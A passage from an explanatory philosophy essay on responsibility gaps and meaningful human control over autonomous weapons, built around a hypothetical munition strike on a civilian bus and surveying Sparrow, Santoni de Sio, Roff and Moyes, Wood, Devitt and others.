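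Matthias accepts that some ordinary accidents are nobody's fault. If a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm while a technician steers it from Earth with a twenty-minute signal delay, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. It is not obvious why the lift case should be a responsibility gap and the Mars case only an accident. His best answer is that errors are a normal part of how learning machines work, and that people depend on these machines more and more. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". Much of the later debate is about whether the manufacturer's responsibility is a separate question.

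### The bombed column

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar idea to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It makes no targeting error. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but they do not justify it. We would charge a human pilot with a war crime. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

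1. Fighting justly requires that we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in a war, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because they warned users of the weapon's limits, or because it made choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commander is not responsible, because her orders influenced what the weapon did but did not determine it.
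4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So nobody is responsible for the killing.
7. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow gives three reasons for the first step. Killing people without anyone having to take responsibility treats them like vermin. Grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. And unless we can identify those responsible for war crimes, we cannot prosecute them, which would make wars worse. He accepts that accidents can cause deaths for which nobody is responsible, so he objects only to kinds of weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

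The fourth step depends on what counts as punishment. Someone could dismantle the aircraft, but Sparrow thinks this would punish the machine only if it suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

Steps 3 and 4 may seem to conflict, because they treat the machine as independent enough to excuse the commander but not to be responsible itself. Sparrow responds by comparing the machine to a child soldier. Children make their own decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children do not grasp the moral weight of what they do. An army could close the gap by declaring the commander always responsible, but it would then risk punishing her for something she could not control. Using the weapon would therefore be unfair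 either to its victims, if nobody is held responsible, or to the commander, if she is.

This argument does not apply directly to the munition that hit the bus, because the munition does not learn or revise its aims. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, published by the IEET, uses the term "strong autonomy" for machines that act for reasons of their own and in the light of their own experience. A munition following a target profile does neither. Sparrow compares existing weapons to long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk of a stray shell when they fire, so he would probably hold the commander responsible. But nobody could predict that the bus would return to civilian use either. If a lack of foresight and control excuses people, it should do so whether the uncertainty comes from the machine or, as here, from events on the road.

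Sparrow thinks that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem only for a while, because faster combat and jammed communications will push armies to do without approval. He also raises the case of a pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot has made the final decision but based it on a judgement that was not their own.

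### The commander who knowingly takes a risk

Many philosophers reject step 3 and hold the commander responsible. They argue that she controls whether anyone is exposed to the weapon, even if she does not control what it attacks.

A person controls an outcome if it would occur in all relevantly similar situations in which she gave a certain order, and in none in which she did not. An officer who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular building controls the bombing. If she instead sends a weapon to patrol a region and attack whatever lawful targets it finds, she controls whether anything in the region is at risk, but not whether the weapon hits any particular target, because on a slightly different day it might have found another. Similarly, the commander in the bus case controlled whether vehicles on the road would be exposed to her munition for two hours, but not whether that bus was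 hit at 15.20.

Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. He found it peculiar to treat a "smart" weapon like a stray shell, because people expect smart weapons to be more reliable, yet on this view more autonomy would mean less confidence about what the weapon will hit. But a weapon can hit the wrong target less often and still make errors that are harder to predict, and a commander who accepts that trade-off does so knowingly.

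The child soldier comparison also supports a responsibility gap less well than it first appears to. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that a gap can exist when two ten-year-olds murder a toddler and their parents could not have foreseen it, but deny that one exists when adults arm children and send them to fight. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in and around Uganda, is responsible for what its child soldiers did, as are his adult lieutenants. It is negligent to hand a dangerous tool to someone who is not competent to use it, even if they are nearly competent. By the same reasoning, the fact that a machine is nearly a moral agent does not excuse the general who deploys it.

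Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) objects to the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. If the machine's decisions are not genuine, nothing intervenes between the human choice and the killing.

Seumas Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon knowing, or failing to learn, that its effects are unpredictable are responsible for the unjust harm that results. Designers and manufacturers who had the same information share that responsibility. In many cases, this answers the excuse that nobody could have known what the weapon would do.

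Blame for the launch still differs from blame for the deaths. Devitt's *Bad, mad, and cooked* describes reckless people as able to foresee harm but doing nothing to prevent it. If the commander launched despite a report that soldiers usually returned requisitioned buses within the hour, she was reckless. Suppose another commander had the same report and launched an identical munition over another road, where no bus happened to come. If each controlled only a risk, and people are responsible only for what they control, then the two deserve equal blame and nobody is responsible for the nine deaths themselves.

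Three claims conflict here: the commander did not control whether this bus was hit, responsibility requires control, and she is responsible for the deaths of the people on it. Someone could reject the third claim and blame her only for the risk, or loosen the second so that people are responsible for the foreseeable results of their choices. Loosening the second claim is closer to how people judge Hart's drunken captain, who chose to drink but may have had no control left when the ship went down.

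The captain, however, is to blame because drinking was a fault. If the commander took every reasonable precaution, we can still trace the deaths to her launch, but launching was not a fault. She is answerable for her decision and may well owe an apology, but she does not deserve blame. Holding commanders responsible for risk therefore closes the responsibility gap only for reckless and negligent launches, which could be most of the bad ones.

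### How reliable the weapon has to be

Even when a weapon is launched carefully, Simpson and Müller reject the first step of Sparrow's argument as he states it. They argue that justice in war requires a fair distribution of risk, not that someone be to blame for every wrongful death.

Simpson and Müller start with the example of a bridge, and call the degree of reliability required of it the tolerance level. Public authorities set this level by deciding what the bridge must withstand, an engineer builds it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses in conditions it should have withstood, the authorities, the engineer or a driver did something wrong. But the deaths may be nobody's fault if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, since a stronger bridge would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere.

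The same division of duties would apply to weapons. Governments would set and enforce the standard, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only within specified limits. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Some civilians might still die without anyone having failed, for example if the standard allowed one attack on a civilian for every hundred on combatants. Simpson and Müller call this a gap in blameworthiness and accept it. The attack infringed the dead civilians' right not to be attacked, but using the weapon was still permissible. Compensation might be due, as it might be from a company that sells a useful malaria drug with a rare but serious side effect.

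A natural objection is that this lets one side make its own soldiers safer at the expense of enemy civilians. Simpson and Müller take it seriously, because they do not think that a lower total of deaths justifies everything. To show why, they imagine 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 will die. These are three ways of reducing the toll:

| Policy | Who bears the risk | Expected deaths |
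|---|---|---|
| E | All 20 million face a risk of 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million face 1 in 19 million; the other 1 million face 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million face no risk; the other 10 million face 1 in 1 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but leaves a million people worse off than before, and those people could reasonably object. Under policy G everyone gains, though some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble G, because one side's soldiers would be out of danger and the other side's civilians would face less risk than from a human army. They require the risk to civilians to be both lower than human forces would impose and as low as is technologically feasible.

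In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable but think this proposal comes close to assuming what it needs to show. Engineers know what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but this is still disputed for AI systems whose behaviour depends on many companies and on their surroundings. They also fear that a "technologically feasible" standard would leave the decision to engineers, who may sincerely believe they did all anyone could expect. In medicine, courts have moved away from relying solely on doctors' opinions of what counts as malpractice.

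If the standard requires that 99 per cent of the vehicles the munition hits match its profile, the destruction of the bus counts as a success, because the bus matched. If the standard instead limits the share of strikes that kill civilians, it counts as a failure, but one failure does not show that the weapon is below standard. An inquiry would need to know about many other launches, just as one patient's hallucinations are not enough to judge whether a drug is safe. A government can use a standard of this kind to decide whether to buy the weapon, but the driver's family cannot use it to find out whether anyone wronged him.

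### Many hands

Sparrow examines the programmer, the commander and the machine one at a time. Some philosophers reject step 5 and look for responsibility in the group.

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to find anyone who did enough, or knew enough, to be responsible for it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. In the bus case, an analyst reported that the road was clear of civilians, an engineer wrote the matching software, a procurement official chose a munition without a communications link to save money, and a training officer taught crews that two hours was a normal setting. Each could say that the harm depended on what the others did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced this problem long before machine learning. AI makes it worse by adding more contributors and hard-to-explain components.

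Sometimes, though, people in the group did meet the conditions for responsibility, but nobody can identify them. Better records would help. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US defence college DKI APCSS, argues that human decisions under fire have always been opaque, and that AI can leave a more objective record of what information people considered and which options they rejected. Such a record would show if the analyst had ignored a report of civilians on the road. It would also show if nobody had done anything wrong, in which case more detail would not identify anyone to blame.

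Miller's theory of joint responsibility is the most developed version of the group reply. People act jointly when each does their part, believing that together they will achieve a shared end, which each has because the others do. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew studies close-up images and confirms it, the crew's commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each of them is individually responsible for the killing, jointly with the others, so responsibility does not shrink as the group grows.

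He adds that armies can create responsibilities by redesigning roles. If someone's job includes confirming every half hour that a road is still clear, and they fail to, they are at fault where previously nobody would have been. Marcus Schulzke similarly argued in 2013 that responsibility for autonomous weapons should be distributed along the chain of command, because senior officers and civilian leaders set the constraints within which the weapons operate. According to the editorial in Lucas, Syse and colleagues (2023), *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, Patrick Taylor Smith also proposes collective responsibility to resolve both the responsibility gap and the problem of many hands.

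Miller's account fits a drone crew better than a supply chain. The crew shared the aim of killing that man if he was burying a bomb. The engineer who wrote the matching software two years earlier may have had no aim concerning that road, commander or even war. We could widen the shared aim to something like "supplying effective weapons" to include the engineer, but then almost everyone in the defence industry would be jointly responsible for every strike, and we could no longer use joint responsibility to distinguish between them.

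If the analyst, engineer, official and commander all did what they should have done, adding their contributions together does not make the group guilty. The army as an organisation may still be at fault if it was careless in a way that no individual was, for instance because nobody had the job of asking how the parts fitted together. Miller's redesigned roles would help in that case. He also thinks that armies should not use weapons that humans cannot override, such as the munition in the bus case, so he does not use joint responsibility to defend every weapon.

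### Four things that can be missing

People who disagree about whether a gap exists are often talking about different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four, to which the bus case supplies examples:

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the bus case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
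| Moral accountability | People able to explain their reasons and actions to one another | The commander cannot explain why the software matched this vehicle |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain themselves to a body that can judge them | The manufacturer will not tell a board of inquiry how the software works |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | The engineer assumes that civilian traffic is the army's concern and never tests for it |

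Matthias and Sparrow are concerned mainly with culpability. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, when nobody is culpable, people who can count on an excuse have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and people may direct their anger at a scapegoat. But accountability is separate from culpability, since an inquiry can hold a blameless commander to account and a guilty officer may never face an inquiry.

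The distinction shows which remedies can work. Software that explains its output may help the commander explain her actions, but an explanation that arrives a week after the strike does not help her foresee or prevent the deaths. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a trained commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission can deserve blame even if nobody can explain how the system works.

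Calling all four "gaps" stretches the word. If the engineer should have tested for civilian traffic and did not, the engineer meets the conditions for blame. Someone who fails in their active responsibility is often culpable for that failure, which leaves no gap in culpability. The last row of the table is therefore better read as a warning about how gaps and disasters come about than as another case in which nobody is responsible.

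### Denying the gap, tolerating it, volunteering to fill it

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), rejects the narrow idea of responsibility on which steps 4 and 6 rely. He sees holding someone responsible as a flexible practice that takes several forms and can extend to new technology. Even when nobody deserves punishment, we can demand reasons, express disapproval, and correct or restrict the people and machines involved. This describes persuasively what people do after a disaster. It helps less in deciding whether anybody deserves blame for the bus, because restricting a munition's use does not amount to finding that someone wronged the passengers.

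John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), accepts that gaps exist but denies that they are always bad, which undermines the move from step 6 to step 7. Some decisions are tragic because every option seriously wrongs someone, and the person who decides bears a heavy moral and psychological burden. Delegating some of these decisions to machines could spare people that burden. The idea is attractive in cases like that of a doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients. War is full of tragic choices too, but an attacker can usually choose not to attack, and the doctor has no such alternative. Most of the harm also falls on people on the other side, who have no reason to want the attacker's conscience relieved.

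Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but think that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance. They call this a "blank check". If a general signs one before the munitions are launched, it is less unfair to hold her responsible, because she agreed to it. She can take on duties to explain, to compensate and to resign, and these may matter a good deal to the victims' families. But if the launch was careful, agreeing to take the blame does not make her deserve it.

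Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard set a stricter test in a 2022 paper. Responsibility must be fair to assign, and the person who bears it must accept it as a judgement on her own character. Since nobody can foresee everything an autonomous weapon will do, those who design or use one can meet this test only by taking what the paper calls a moral gambit, in which they hope that nothing unforeseen will happen and accept responsibility if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard consider this gamble permissible for non-lethal systems but not for lethal ones, because the stakes are too high and the victims bear the loss. They therefore reach much the same conclusion as Sparrow, even though they allow that people can accept responsibility for what they did not foresee. Critics could reply that human soldiers are unpredictable too, and that every commander who sends troops into a town takes a similar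 gamble with civilians' lives.

### Whom people actually blame

Philosophers' judgements about responsibility may differ from other people's. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen tested this in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), a survey experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany based on Sparrow's story of the surrendering soldiers. Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous system itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. They were also strongly inclined to want someone punished, which conflicts with the idea that there might be nobody who deserves it.

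None of this shows that a machine can be responsible. People may call a machine responsible in the causal sense, as Hart's captain called the winter storms responsible, or because they are angry and it is the obvious target. Even a sincere belief that the aircraft deserves blame would not show that it can suffer punishment, as Sparrow's condition requires. The survey also concerned a fictional machine with reasons of its own, so it may be weak evidence of how people would react to a munition that matches vehicle shapes.

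The tendency to excuse the humans matters more in practice. It appeared in three countries with different legal and cultural traditions. If people blame a reckless commander less because a machine carried out the strike, armies gain an excuse they do not deserve. The desire for punishment could have the opposite effect, leading people to punish whoever is nearest, such as the duty officer who pressed the key without a picture of the bus. Danaher warned of this in 2016, describing a "retribution gap" between people's desire to punish and the absence of anyone who deserves it.

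### When everyone took care

Suppose that everyone in the bus case acted well. The army has records of sixty buses that the enemy requisitioned, and the enemy kept each one at least overnight. Drones have detected no civilians on the road for three weeks. The engineer tested the profile against ordinary traffic, and the manual includes a warning that the munition cannot detect who is inside a vehicle. The commander asked about all of this and set the window at two hours, the shortest that would stop the soldiers from reaching the front. The nine people still die, and replies that depend on finding a reckless launch, a breach of a standard or a neglected role cannot identify anyone to blame.

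In an ordinary accident of war, by comparison, a gun crew shells the bus at 13.40 while the soldiers are still near it. In the half minute before the shell lands, a farmer and her son come out of a side track on a cart, and both die. The crew had looked and had no reason to expect anyone. Few people would say that this leaves a gap in responsibility. Most would call it a terrible accident, and Sparrow explicitly allows for such accidents.

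In both cases people die and nobody deserves blame. To call the deaths on the bus a responsibility gap, we have to think that someone *ought* to be responsible for them, though nobody need be for the deaths on the cart. The first step of Sparrow's argument has to establish that difference, but his reasons for that step give only limited support here. There is no crime to deter, and the commander did not treat the people on the road like vermin, since she made an effort to find out whether anyone was there. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow himself grants that none of the criticisms he has considered up to that point rules out using such weapons in some constrained roles, and he then looks for a deeper objection in the idea of respect.

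His point about the relatives is stronger. The commander can tell them why she launched, what she checked and why she chose two hours. She cannot tell them why anyone mistook the bus for a troop carrier, because nobody did. A pilot who had bombed it by mistake could at least have said, "I thought they were soldiers." The gun crew could not say this to the farmer's family either, so the problem is not unique to autonomous weapons. But the crew had last looked half a minute earlier, while the commander's information was well over an hour old. The longer and wider a weapon searches, the more often nobody will be able to give the relatives such an answer, and the harder it becomes to treat these deaths as exceptions.

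The number of launches also changes the judgement. Neta Crawford, whose work *Bad, mad, and cooked* draws on, distinguishes genuine accidents from civilian deaths that result systematically from how a military is organised, and from those that are foreseeable, though unintended, results of its rules, weapons and tactics. She argues that armed forces often describe the systematic deaths as accidents. A single careful launch that kills nine people may well be an accident. But if an army launches four hundred such munitions a month, and its own tests imply that about two will hit civilian vehicles, those deaths are an expected result of policy, even if nobody can predict which launches will cause them. The commander can truthfully say that she had no reason to expect civilians on that road, but the officials who approved four hundred launches knew that civilians would be on some roads, and they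 must justify approving that many.

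## What would count as human control over an autonomous weapon?

Officials who approve four hundred launches a month can reply that a human controlled every one. Whether that is true of the munition that hit the bus depends on what counts as control. The commander chose its target profile, search area and time limit, but she could not change anything after 14.00. Philosophers, campaigners and military researchers have tried to specify what makes human control over such a weapon "meaningful", and their accounts differ on whether hers was.

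### Two premises and a list

Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for diplomats in Geneva, starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who merely presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control.

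These premises rule out a wholly unattended machine and a duty officer who confirms a strike without a picture of the target. They leave open everything in between, and Roff and Moyes treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that diplomats still have to work out a definition. To help them, the briefing considers what gives people control over technology in general, and arrives at four elements:

- **Technology:** it is predictable and reliable, and an ordinary operator can find out what it is doing and why.
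- **Information:** the user knows what outcome is sought, how the technology works and what surroundings it will work in.
- **Timely action:** a person starts the process while the information about the surroundings is still relevant, and something or someone can intervene in time.
- **Accountability:** people know that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

The commander does fairly well on this list. Her munition was predictable, she understood it, and what she knew about the road was correct when she launched. It is less clear that timely intervention was possible. Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene in place of a human, so the self-destruct timer might count, but it would have gone off at 16.00, forty minutes too late to save the passengers. Whether the commander had control therefore depends on how much of each element is enough. The briefing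 acknowledges that this may be difficult to specify in detail and that where to draw the line is a political choice.

It is firmer about requiring human control over each individual attack. A general who approves a campaign does not control the attacks within it just by approving it, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next without a human order and a new legal judgement. Roff and Moyes fear that armies will otherwise stretch "attack" to cover whatever a weapon does over a wide area and a long time. But the law does not specify how large an attack may be, and one attack can include several strikes on several objects. The rule would restrain a swarm that searched a province for a week, but it does little to restrain a munition that strikes once.

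### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a more exact theory, built on the two parts of Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, responsiveness to reasons and ownership. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that someone in the street needs his help and still be unable to go out, because the process that produces his behaviour does not respond to the reason he recognises. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin does have ownership, because she has made the coin part of her way of deciding and so cannot blame it for the result.

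Fischer and Ravizza considered processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to processes that run through several people and machines, and derive from it two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

*Tracking* requires the whole decision-making system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan turns on the Wimbledon final, sees Federer beat Nadal and concludes that Federer is champion. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Later that day Federer wins again. The fan's belief was true and he had good grounds for it, but he did not know it, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Similarly, a weapon that hits soldiers tracks the difference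 between soldiers and civilians only if it would not have attacked them had they been civilians.

*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Nobody has to meet these conditions at the moment of the harm, just as Hart's drunken captain can be responsible for the wreck because he chose to drink.

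Like other defenders of control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider it necessary for acceptable use but not sufficient.

### Applying the two conditions to the bus

1. **Identify the system.** It includes the munition, the commander, her intelligence officer and the surveillance drone.
2. **Identify the relevant reasons.** Soldiers on board were a reason to strike the bus, and villagers on board were a decisive reason not to.
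3. **Vary the facts before launch.** If the drone had filmed villagers getting out of the bus at 13.30, the commander would not have launched. Up to 14.00 the system tracked the relevant reasons.
4. **Vary the facts after launch.** A small car would not have matched the profile, so the munition would have let it pass. But it would have struck a bus of the right length whether it carried soldiers, villagers or nobody, and no other part of the system could stop it. The system no longer tracked the difference that mattered most.
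5. **Look for a person with both kinds of understanding.** The commander knew that the munition could not detect who was inside a vehicle, and she knew that she would have to answer for the launch. The tracing condition holds.

On a strict reading, she lacked meaningful control when the bus was hit, although the strike traces back to her. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only "sufficient" responsiveness and expect people to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. On this more lenient reading, someone who knew that 398 of 400 such launches had spared civilian vehicles might find that sufficient.

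Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They hold that this weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. A stranger result follows if the commander in the bus case wants every bus on that road destroyed, whoever is in it. Her control is then complete, while the careful commander's was not, even though the munition, the settings and the deaths are the same.

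This makes sense in a theory of responsibility, since the indifferent commander is plainly guilty, but it is awkward in a rule about weapons, because the same weapon could pass or fail depending on what the person who launched it wanted. The law could instead specify the relevant reasons, so that sparing civilians always counts, whatever the commander thinks. People would then have to agree on which reasons count and how much, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect them to disagree.

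### Control without steering

A weapon can meet the two conditions without anyone controlling it during an engagement. The Phalanx, a gun that has defended warships since 1980, finds, tracks and shoots at incoming threats and then checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input, as Sari describes. In the open sea, with no other traffic nearby, almost anything that approaches a ship the way a missile does is a missile, so the gun reacts to what the captain has reason to shoot down. If the captain also understands the gun and accepts that she will answer for switching it on, both conditions are met.

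The gun counts as under human control largely because the sea around it is empty, and the same gun might not count beside a busy airport. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can gain control by changing a machine's surroundings as well as the machine, for instance by giving self-driving cars a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

An operator who approves a strike, on the other hand, may add no control. The duty officer who confirms the strike at 15.19 without a picture would press the key whether the bus carried soldiers or villagers, so his presence makes the system no more responsive. Tracing could still succeed through the commander, but it may not. Suppose the programmers know what the munition cannot do, but assume that commanders will make sure it is used properly. The commanders accept that responsibility, but poor training has led them to overestimate the munition.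 Nobody both understands the munition's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so tracing fails too, and the system meets neither condition even with a human in the loop.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore take a middle position in an older dispute. Peter Asaro had argued that a person must take a decision close in time to each attack. Mark Roorda had replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can extend across time and distance, but doubt that existing procedures ensure it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess beforehand, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in the particular surroundings, whether anyone can deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and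 how well its operators are trained. A procedure can require a general to make these assessments even if she is unable to make them.

### Three jobs for a human

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini begin with three roles they want a human to play. First, the human acts as a fail-safe, catching mistakes that a machine makes and a person would not, such as taking a turtle for a rifle, an error researchers have induced in image-recognition software. Second, the human keeps accountability possible, because a criminal court could establish that person's knowledge and intentions. Third, the human acts as a moral agent, so that a decision to kill comes from a being capable of moral decisions.

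No single level of control serves all three purposes for every weapon. If planning beforehand were always enough, a weapon could keep searching for targets for hours after the facts behind the plan had changed. Requiring a person to choose each target would force armies to give up systems that shoot down incoming shells, though hardly anyone objects to those systems. A human veto is not always enough either, because people tend to trust the machine and fast weapons leave them little time to intervene.

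Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore make strict control the default, in which a human selects the target, if necessary from a list that software proposes. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons, tasks and places. A human veto might be enough for a gun that defends a ship against missiles. Launching a weapon and leaving it to select its own targets would be unacceptable unless the area was so small and the time so short that the human had really chosen the targets. Under this scheme nobody could use the munition in the bus case, which searched a wide strip for two hours with no link to anyone.

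That verdict is clear, but the default would prohibit some uses that spare civilians, such as a munition that targets only radars in an empty desert, until states agreed to permit them. In a forum that works by consensus, one state could block every exception. Defenders of the default can answer that it shifts the burden from those who want limits to the states that want the weapons.

### What the control is for

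Control that does one of the three jobs may not do the others. Davidovic (2023) argues in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* that people should state what they want control for before they design it. She identifies five purposes, which the last column of this table applies to the bus.

| Purpose | What would serve it | Possible change in the bus case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | A human wherever the evidence shows that this reduces errors | A video link or a shorter time window, whichever spares more civilians in trials |
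| Responsibility and accountability | A clear assignment of responsibility and a way to find out why the system did what it did | A named officer signs for each launch, and the munition records its sensor readings |
| Morality and dignity | A human as the last link before a death | An officer looks at the bus and decides |
| Democratic engagement and consent | People whom the system affects can understand and challenge it | Hard to provide for enemy civilians; a parliament could at least debate the rules |
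| Institutional stability | Visible human involvement, even if it changes no outcome | A duty officer presses a key |

The safest option may be to have no human involved at the moment of firing. If trials showed that tired operators with a video link made more mistakes than a munition with a ten-minute window, someone who cared only about safety should choose the munition, but someone who thinks that being killed by a machine violates human dignity should still want the operator. More precise engineering would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about the purpose of control.

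The bottom row covers the button-pressing that Roff and Moyes do not count as control. Davidovic notes, without defending it as a goal, that institutions sometimes want the appearance of control because it builds trust. An army with that motive could meet every demand for human involvement without changing what happens to the people on the road.

In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) argues that rules for military AI need a careful taxonomy of the ways humans can exert control. According to a summary by PRIO (2025), a peace research institute in Oslo, the taxonomy separates the purposes of human engagement (why people should be involved) from its types (how they are involved) and its targets (what the policy governs). In the bus case, setting the time window and vetoing the strike would be different types of engagement. The policy might govern the strike, the matching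 software or the decision to buy a munition without a link. The rule "a human must be in control" leaves purpose, type and target unspecified, so an army can pick whichever combination is cheapest.

### Deciding everything before launch

Wood (2026) argues that people can keep meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can supervise or recall, provided they set its limits well. Some limits are physical. For example, a weapon with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away. Others concern where and when the weapon operates, which sensors it uses, how certain a match must be before it strikes, and which markings identify things it must never attack.

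Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its use near a building site would probably be unacceptable. In farmland it might be acceptable at night, when farmers are asleep but tanks are still in the field. The person who deploys the weapon makes up for its crudeness by choosing where and when to use it. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and he holds that humans need to be in the policy loop.

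Wood objects to the demand for control over individual attacks. If it means that a person must take part in each attack, he argues, it would outlaw missile defences that have been in use for decades and amount to a disguised ban. But Wood and Roff disagree less than this suggests, because Roff has since written, as Wood notes, that meaningful human control was never an argument for direct physical control.

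Wood's more fundamental objection to tracking is that a person can control a device that does not respond to his moral reasons. For example, a smart thermostat might learn to keep an office comfortable for its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, although the cold will make a visiting colleague with a medical condition ill. The thermostat does not respond to the owner's moral reason for keeping the room warm, but Wood thinks the owner still controls it and has merely forgotten his colleague. Likewise, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air does not control where each bullet lands, but still controls the rifle and is using it with criminal negligence.

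These examples show that controlling a device is different from controlling the consequences of using it. They also make control rather easy to achieve. If the blind shooter has it, so does nearly anyone whose weapon works as the manual describes, and moral judgment then depends on whether the user was negligent. Wood does add a stricter requirement: users must know a weapon well enough to reasonably foresee its effects and narrow the range of outcomes. The commander in the bus case seems to meet it, since she knew that the munition would strike any bus in the strip and had good grounds for thinking that only soldiers would be in one. On Wood's account she had meaningful control, but on a strict reading of tracking she did not, even though the facts are not in dispute.

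Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand over their will. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon has to think through the engagement in advance, so the weapon can extend her will. An officer who approves whatever targets a computer suggests may have stopped deciding. If that is right, a weapon with nobody in the loop can give a human more control than software that waits for approval. Evidence about operators is needed to show how often officers give up their judgement this way.

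### Command instead of control

Military writers have proposed replacing "control" with "command". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) discusses machines that act too fast for a person to follow, too slowly to hold a person's attention, or in numbers too large to oversee. She suggests that commanders authorise such machines through an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state which treatments they would refuse once they can no longer speak for themselves. Before signing, the commander would work through simulations, slowed down for fast machines and sped up for slow ones. The directive would also cover what the machine must not do and when doing nothing would be wrong, for example if an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission came across people stranded at sea.

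Under the medical model, consent is invalid if doctors withheld important facts. Devitt similarly thinks that a commander who receives partial information to suit someone else's agenda cannot be fully responsible for what she signs. But Devitt also reports extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change fast and in ways nobody discussed. She answers that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to a few functions and will not change their minds.

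That reply misses part of the difficulty. The changes that defeat medical directives are mostly changes in circumstances, and the munition killed the bus passengers because it kept following its instructions after the circumstances had changed. A patient's directive also normally guides a relative or doctor at the bedside who can see that it does not fit the case, whereas nobody was in a position to see this for the munition.

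In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending the military practice of mission command to machines. Under mission command, which has roots in nineteenth-century Prussia, a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve the result. Hepworth and colleagues object that "control" implies constant supervision, which an enemy can break by jamming the communications link and which sacrifices the speed that made the machine attractive.

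The objection has force against anyone who insists on a permanent link, but a munition differs from a human subordinate. A lieutenant sent to stop troop buses would have seen villagers at the windows and held fire, because he would have understood that the commander wanted to stop soldiers. The munition could only match a length and a heat pattern on a strip of road. Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Bunker, compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do. They find that machines meet the principles of competence and risk acceptance but not mutual trust. For shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative, their answer is "yes and no", depending on the context. These four principles let a human subordinate depart from the letter of an order when the facts change. Until machines meet them, "command" accurately describes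 the commander's role but overstates what the machine can do.

### When the surroundings change

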